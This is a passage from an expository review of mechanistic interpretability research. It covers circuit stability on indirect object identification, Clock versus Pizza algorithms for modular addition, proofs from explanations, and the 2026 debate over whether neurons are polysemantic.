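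They also depend on which circuit counts as correct. ACDC and two other methods had seemed to miss parts of known circuits in tiny transformers compiled from programs. Miller and colleagues noticed that the reference circuits were based on replacing activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with activations from other inputs. When the reference circuits were based on the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three recovered them perfectly.

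Exact ablation of every connection is slow, and newer methods estimate its effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = gradient × (corrupted activation − clean activation).

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the resulting circuits are. Even with exact ablation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. When the effect was estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

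Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They measured agreement between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. Averaged over three models and three tasks, agreement was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With newly generated prompts, it was 0.790. The resampling may partly explain the lower figure, because it typically leaves out more than a third of the original prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

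Changing the method altered the circuits more. On the IOI task in a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one way of estimating the gradient produced a circuit of nine connections, only one of which appeared in the most typical circuit. But these circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were already poor explanations. The results show that a single automated run is weak evidence that any particular connection belongs in a circuit. They do not directly test the hand-built circuit, and GPT-2 small was more stable than the Llama models. Méloux and colleagues also allow that there may be a stable core surrounded by connections that vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly questions the habit of speaking of "the IOI circuit", and describes structurally different circuits that implement the same computation.

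### Membership and role

All these tests check whether a head matters for the task. "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) also assigned roles to heads, such as moving names. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality cannot test those roles, because every score would stay the same if someone swapped the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition".

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how far the usual evidence supports claims about the roles of attention heads. The study used three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke looked for heads whose removal particularly harmed one kind of task, checked that a probe could read task information from them, and confirmed that restoring their activations repaired the damage. Quirke then moved the activations into a prompt that asked for a different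 operation. If a head selects addition, for example, its activation should push the model's answer to a subtraction prompt towards the sum.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests on questions about clock times, and restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch between prompts with the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something broader than a choice of operation. No head tested this way transferred an operation cleanly.

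Quirke does not rule out the existence of such heads. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method detected a known function vector when the prompt left the task open, but that vector could not override an explicit instruction. The study also did not include GPT-2's IOI heads.

Some of those heads have better evidence for their roles than the heads Quirke tested. Reversing the signals in the S-inhibition heads reversed the model's preference, by an amount that a simple formula predicts. Wang and colleagues also had a matched control for the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with activations from prompts with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while using prompts with a different name in the same position had less than 8%. These heads therefore pass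 on where the repeated name was and hardly anything about which name it was. However, all these patches used prompts from one family of sentence templates, which is an easier test than moving an operation between different requests.

Other labels are less well supported. The suggestion that negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes was speculation, and "backup name mover" covers heads that do different things in the intact model. Even "induction head" only partly fits here, because these heads supply a position to the S-inhibition heads instead of predicting the next token. The team did not work out how they do this, and did not repeat the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had used to establish the original induction mechanism.

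The main mechanism in the 2022 account still holds: some heads detect a repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass on its position, and name movers copy the other name. Interventions with specific predictions support this account, and the same heads turned up again on new kinds of prompt. The exact list of 26 heads and their connections is less certain, because the circuit was incomplete by the 2022 paper's own test and includes unnecessary connections. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still introduces the task through the name movers and S-inhibition heads, the parts with the strongest support.

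## Which algorithm a small network uses for modular addition

Networks that do arithmetic are easier to check than GPT-2, because researchers can run them on every possible input and write each candidate algorithm as a formula. The standard test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The evidence is about as complete as any in interpretability, yet researchers still disagree about which algorithm the networks use.

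### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The transformer soon memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it saw during training, but it began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

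They concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Its score for each possible answer *c* is a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w* = 2π*k*/113,

where the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Each term is largest when *c* is the right answer.

For example, hours on a clock add modulo 12. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so 7 and 8 become 210° and 240°. These angles sum to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The score for 3 is cos 360° = 1, the scores for 2 and 4 are 0.87, and the score for 9, on the opposite side, is −1.

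The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it has to combine them by multiplying:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

For 7 and 8 these give 0 and 1, the coordinates of the point at 90°.

With 113 numbers, a single circle with *k* = 1 would score the right answer only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network instead uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

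Nanda and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights | The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of its size |
| Activations | For 433 of the 512 neurons, products and sums of sines and cosines at one frequency explain over 85% of the variance |
| Formula fit | The weighted sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits |
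| Ablation | Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss significantly, and removing everything else lowers it by 70% |

Nanda and colleagues also replaced the logits with the fitted formula, which reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% of variance that the formula leaves out therefore seems to be noise that slightly raises the loss. They used the five frequencies to follow training and found that the mechanism formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

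Much of this evidence would look the same for any algorithm that places numbers on circles at these five frequencies. Only the products of sines and cosines and the exact form of the logits are direct evidence of how the network combines the two numbers.

### Averaging the points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described a rival that needs no multiplication. The rival, the Pizza, averages the two points on the circle. To see where the midpoint lies, write *s* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 and *d* = *w*(*a* − *b*)/2, so that *wa* = *s* + *d* and *wb* = *s* − *d*. Then

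cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) = (cos *s* cos *d* − sin *s* sin *d*) + (cos *s* cos *d* + sin *s* sin *d*)

= 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2).

The same steps give sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*) = 2 sin *s* cos *d*. Halving both sums gives the midpoint, cos *d* · (cos *s*, sin *s*). This point lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers.

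The table shows four pairs that add up to 3 modulo 12.

| Pair | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre | Clock score for 3 | Pizza score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 | 225° | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1, 2 | 45° | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6, 9 | 225° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5, 10 | 225° | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |

All four midpoints lie on one line, and doubling either angle gives 90°, or 3 o'clock. A network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Its neurons compute absolute values easily, since they output positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into 0 (a function called ReLU), and |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting score is

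|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The two algorithms differ in the first factor, which the Clock lacks. Under the Pizza, the score for the right answer should fall as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. Opposite pairs, such as 0 and 6 or 1 and 7, all have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot use the midpoint to distinguish their sums. A network can compensate by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

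Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both numbers equal attention. In the second network, but not the first, the logit for the right answer varied with *a* − *b*. When the team kept only one of the second network's circles, accuracy dropped to zero for some values of *a* − *b*, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

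The 75% shows that a formula can fit a network's logits fairly well even when the network uses a different algorithm. If all differences are equally common, the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π², or about 81%, of the other's variance. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured is high enough to suggest that their network's logits followed the Clock formula more closely than a pure Pizza network's would.

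Zhong and colleagues then mixed ordinary and equal attention in varying proportions. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to resemble Clocks, and networks with less tended to resemble Pizzas. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become Clocks. Most networks fitted neither label, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers had arranged their numbers in clean circles. The team left the remaining algorithms for later study.

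### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks compute the sum in the same way. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and plotted the inputs to a group of neurons tuned to one frequency. If the Clock network multiplied as described, all pairs of numbers with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do.

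They explain this with a simple model of a neuron, whose input is

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′).

If the two shifts φ and φ′ are equal, the identity above turns this into 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ) cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), and the neuron responds most strongly when *a* and *b* are close. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons mostly peaked near *a* = *b*, and their distribution was almost the same under ordinary and equal attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

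They also prove that the Clock cannot occur under their assumptions. This adds little by itself, because they assume that each neuron only sums a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, and the Clock has to multiply them. The main evidence is their measurements showing that neurons in trained networks fit the model. These measurements do not invalidate the earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues treated the pattern in the logits as the defining feature of the Pizza, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare what the first layer of neurons receives. Two networks can start from the same disc and still differ in how much their logits depend on *a* − *b*. Whether those networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm should include.

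*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a coarser description that covers both, adapted from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a set of similar answers, and the sets for several frequencies overlap at the correct answer.

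McCracken and colleagues tested this account's prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it held in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. But both algorithms fit the template, so showing that a network fits it doesn't identify which one the network uses. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

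The algorithm a network uses does not determine which neurons carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention to add modulo 31 and found the Clock's formula, not the Pizza's. This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who had found little dependence on *a* − *b* in networks that, like these, receive the two numbers through separate weights. Under ordinary training, the computation was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues equalised the size of each neuron's learning signal, the figure rose to 254, although the formula stayed the same and accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

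Researchers can also miss an algorithm by describing the inputs in the wrong terms. Earlier work on modular multiplication had reported that networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 5. When the numbers are sorted by exponent instead of by size, the same kind of pattern appears as in addition. Linear probes for Othello boards had failed for a similar reason until researchers changed the labels.

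Circles also appear in language models not trained specifically for arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so it works in base 10 instead of using a separate circle for each of these units.

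### Composing permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to output the permutation that results from applying two others in turn. A list of five items has 120 permutations.

They proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to each permutation so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The score for an answer *c* would then be

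trace(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest for the identity matrix, which the product equals when *c* is the right answer. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

Chughtai and colleagues offered the same four kinds of evidence as before. Two matrix traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only those two lowered the loss by 70%. They also found that the network used different matrices in different training runs, and warned that interpreting one network is not enough to understand others.

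Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment but concluded that the neurons instead sort permutations into sets called cosets. One neuron, for example, tests whether the combined permutation is in the set that sends item 1 to position 5. It assigns a number to each of the two permutations being combined, and these numbers add up to zero exactly when the result is in that set. Any other sum is evidence that the result is not in the set, and 25 such tests are enough to identify the combined permutation.

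On this account, the network needs extra neurons to recover the information lost when ReLU discards negative sums, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. When Stander and colleagues did this without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both contributions had no effect, as the cancellation account predicts.

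Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying by 1 or −1. They also proved that counting the cosets shared by two permutations produces scores that correlate with the traces. The match between logits and traces, which had looked like evidence for matrix multiplication, therefore supports coset counting as well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had correctly described single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, a network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron compares one pair of these vectors, so a complete set of five needs 5² = 25 neurons. The number of neurons needed also explains why networks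 learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The rarer family needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

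### Proofs from explanations

The strictest standard researchers have tried is to use an explanation of a network to prove a guarantee about its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this standard with small attention-only transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input always proves how accurate it is. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it identifies cases that do not need separate checks.

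Wu and colleagues applied the method to permutations in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead exceeds that limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

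If the right answer leads by 3 and the scores can shift that lead by at most 2, the real network is certain to be right. If they can shift it by 4, the proof guarantees nothing for that input, even if the network answers correctly. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the third step measures how much the explanation differs from the real network.

The team trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Using the new explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For most of the rest, the explanation gave no guarantee. Inspection showed that many of these networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Ordinary tests had not exposed these gaps, since every network had the properties that the two earlier teams described.

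Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The explanation could still be true, because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify, and Wu and colleagues say they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it.

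The main difficulty is scaling up the proofs. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no pattern add up as they pass through a network, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of them. Their proofs also produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, is a less demanding standard that researchers can use on larger models. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network. Then, in both the algorithm and the network, they replace the variable's value on one input with its value on another. If the network implements the algorithm, the two should give the same output after every such swap. Distributed alignment search automates the matching, and causal scrubbing is a related test.

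Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, the sum of the two numbers modulo 12. While the network processes 7 and 8, the researcher replaces its activations with the matching ones from 2 and 5. The answer should change from 3 to 7. A Clock network would pass this test, but so would a Pizza network, because the midpoint it computes also determines the sum unless that midpoint lies at the centre of the circle.

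A test of the logits can distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. If the researcher inserts activations from 5 and 10, which also sum to 3, the Clock's score for 3 stays at 1 while the Pizza's falls from 0.97 to 0.26. Swaps therefore distinguish between algorithms only if the researcher chooses the right inputs and measures the right output. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same.

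Matching an algorithm's variables to a network's activations raises a deeper problem. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that almost any network matches almost any algorithm if the map between the two can be any nonlinear function. Roughly, this is because activations usually differ from one input to the next, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its activations, computes what the algorithm would do, and substitutes activations that produce that answer. The algorithm is then in the map rather than the network, just as a large probe can learn a task by itself. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly.

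*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many different explanations of one tiny network that all passed the usual tests. A researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes may not notice that others would too.

### What a finite number of experiments can establish

*Same behavior, different mechanism* works out when experiments can settle a claim about how a network computes. The answer depends on the nearest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If the available experiments cannot tell the real mechanism from that one, no amount of data will help. If each experiment provides on average an amount of information *D* that separates them, then establishing the claim with an error rate of at most α takes at least

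log(1/α) / *D*

experiments on average. With α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01, that is about 300.

The paper applies this to the smallest set of components that carries an answer. A set carries an answer if swapping its activations changes the output as predicted more often than some threshold. Thirty recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones all reached 100% accuracy, but with a threshold of 90%, the smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. On indirect object identification, the smallest set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five other models with the same architecture.

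In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the same method certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and the number of interventions needed fell within the range predicted in advance in 89% of the audits. A certificate is only as informative as the claim it certifies. Establishing that at most three heads carry the answer takes many interventions when the best set of three barely clears the threshold. It also doesn't show what those heads compute, so a network using the Clock algorithm and one using the Pizza algorithm could both satisfy the claim.

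## Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

A researcher who says what a component computes is assuming that the component is a sensible unit to describe. Most neurons in the modular addition transformer respond to a single frequency, and the sentiment neuron had raised hopes that neurons in language models would also each respond to one thing. But researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and by 2023 much of the field had stopped treating the single neuron as a useful unit. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that view argued that it was based on a mistake.

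### The cat-and-car neuron

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This evidence was correlational, since the researchers looked at what activated the neuron and judged that these things had nothing in common.

*Zoom In* used another well-known example to explain why a network would mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread, in the next layer, across neurons that mainly detected dogs. The paper took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. This was called superposition. The example was evidence about mechanism because it came from the network's connections, but it was a single circuit. It also covered only the storage half of the proposed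 mechanism. Storing a feature this way is useful only if a later neuron recovers it, which the example didn't show. Probes leave a similar gap when they find information that the network may not use.

### Five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Their basic network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to rebuild the original:

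*h* = *W x*

rebuilt *x* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The network represents only as many features as it has dimensions if the features are active most of the time, but if they are rarely active, it stores extra ones in overlapping directions. With five features and two dimensions, the directions can point to the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose the features A to E are represented by vectors of length 1, spaced 72° apart. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. A bias of −0.31 cancels the overlap between neighbours, and ReLU removes the negative values. The table shows what the network rebuilds when the active features have the value 1.

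| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network identifies A correctly when only A is active. When A and C are active together, it detects neither and wrongly detects B instead. Such errors matter little if features are rarely active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

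Superposition makes polysemantic activations unavoidable here. If A points along the first of the two stored numbers, that number is positive for A, B and E, even if the three are unrelated. But a toy network shows only that superposition can happen, which doesn't establish that it explains neurons in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

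Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen, the simplest of which is rotation. If a network stores feature A as (0.71, 0.71) and feature B as (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both. But the network stores only two features in two dimensions, and they are at right angles, so a linear readout recovers each perfectly. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

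### Scoring descriptions of neurons

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used a score in place of researchers' judgment. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variance in only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. That year, Anthropic researchers also rated neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

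These scores helped turn researchers towards learned dictionaries of features. Yet a low score may result from the scoring method, not from the neuron's lack of a short description. GPT-4 may have failed to find a short description, or the predicting model may have used a good one badly.

High scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron GPT-4 had described was active on all text that mentioned the concept and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed the model's behaviour as the description implied. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence under the original method had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

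A description of a neuron also depends on which texts the researcher examines. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT and looked for what they had in common. The same neuron seemed to encode different simple concepts in different datasets. The researchers traced this illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, so the highest activations in a dataset may be far below the highest the neuron can produce. The illusion also appeared in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not remove the problem.

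### A re-reading of the evidence

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which withdrew the examples from *Zoom In*. Cammarata argued that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly hid the car, and that the spread of the car feature was ordinary generalisation, in which a later neuron builds on whatever earlier parts are useful. Cammarata also knew of no other published circuit with the same structure. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Showing the neuron V-shaped objects that are neither would test this explanation.

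Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of those in the new network's last layer easily interpretable. Across versions that varied 300-fold in size, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If networks mixed unrelated concepts whenever they ran short of neurons, the smallest networks should have mixed them the most.

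This is better evidence against superposition than the missing reader, because it comes from a comparison that could have had the opposite result, but it applies most directly to the retrained networks. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers. Cammarata followed its least legible neurons during training and found that they expanded to cover adjacent concepts, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call it polysemantic, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

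Neurons in language models like Qwen3-32B multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole. The essay's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

Counting poles separately makes neurons look less mixed, because a neuron that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one function, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, seemed to have unrelated functions until researchers noticed that it often predicted the word "boat", which the audit tool had missed because it examined only the preceding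 text. Such reinterpretations are legitimate if the proposed link predicts new cases, but people can find some connection between almost any two contexts. An audit therefore needs a baseline, such as how often the same auditor finds a common thread in texts that activate a random combination of neurons.

The figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 are not directly comparable. The first is the share of neurons whose written descriptions predicted at least half of the variance in their activations, and the second is the share of poles with one main function. The models and tools also differed.

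The essay received enthusiastic praise and sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports three objections from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 test of neuron descriptions, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability.

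Potts's first point was fair to the essay, which describes itself as a working hypothesis, but Goodfire published systematic measurements three weeks after he made it. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible, because a reader can know what most words in a program's source code mean without knowing what the program does. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

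### How many neurons a model uses

Researchers preferred learned features partly because circuits built from neurons seemed to need far too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was partly because earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward block, after it has added its neurons' vectors together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before the sum, where the nonlinear function encourages the network's computation to align with single neurons.

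They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The parents", which calls for "are" over "is". To find a circuit of *k* neurons, they estimated each neuron's effect on the difference between the two logits and kept the *k* largest. They then replaced all other neurons with their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty),

where each term is an average logit difference and "empty" means that they had replaced every neuron. They also replaced only the circuit and checked that the model's preference disappeared.

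Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. In the count of 200, the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two.

The result removes one argument against neurons, but it does not show that each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and cooking would look like a plural neuron on a narrow set of templates, because none of the prompts involve food.

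In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The experts chosen for a token in one layer together contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations and setting the others to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. In a model with an average loss of 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%.

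Setting the weakest activations to zero is a mild ablation because they were already near zero. The test also did not ablate a shared expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported that once the shared expert is counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, up from 7.8% in the original result. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% were needed to stay within the same rise in loss.

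They then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the number a researcher would have to examine went up.

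| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, while the neurons in the table have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts about the next token. Whether neurons are sparse enough to study therefore depends on how much of the model's behaviour one wants to explain.

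A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons activated most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. They had not run this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

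Sparse activation would not rule out superposition in any case. The pentagon arrangement works only because its features are rarely active, and a neuron that responds to five rare, unrelated concepts is also inactive most of the time.

### What a description can predict

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into modes by these connections. Two texts with different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "Tornado", a word unrelated in meaning but with the same ending.

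AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Goodfire tested in several ways:

- Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- Texts written from the description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

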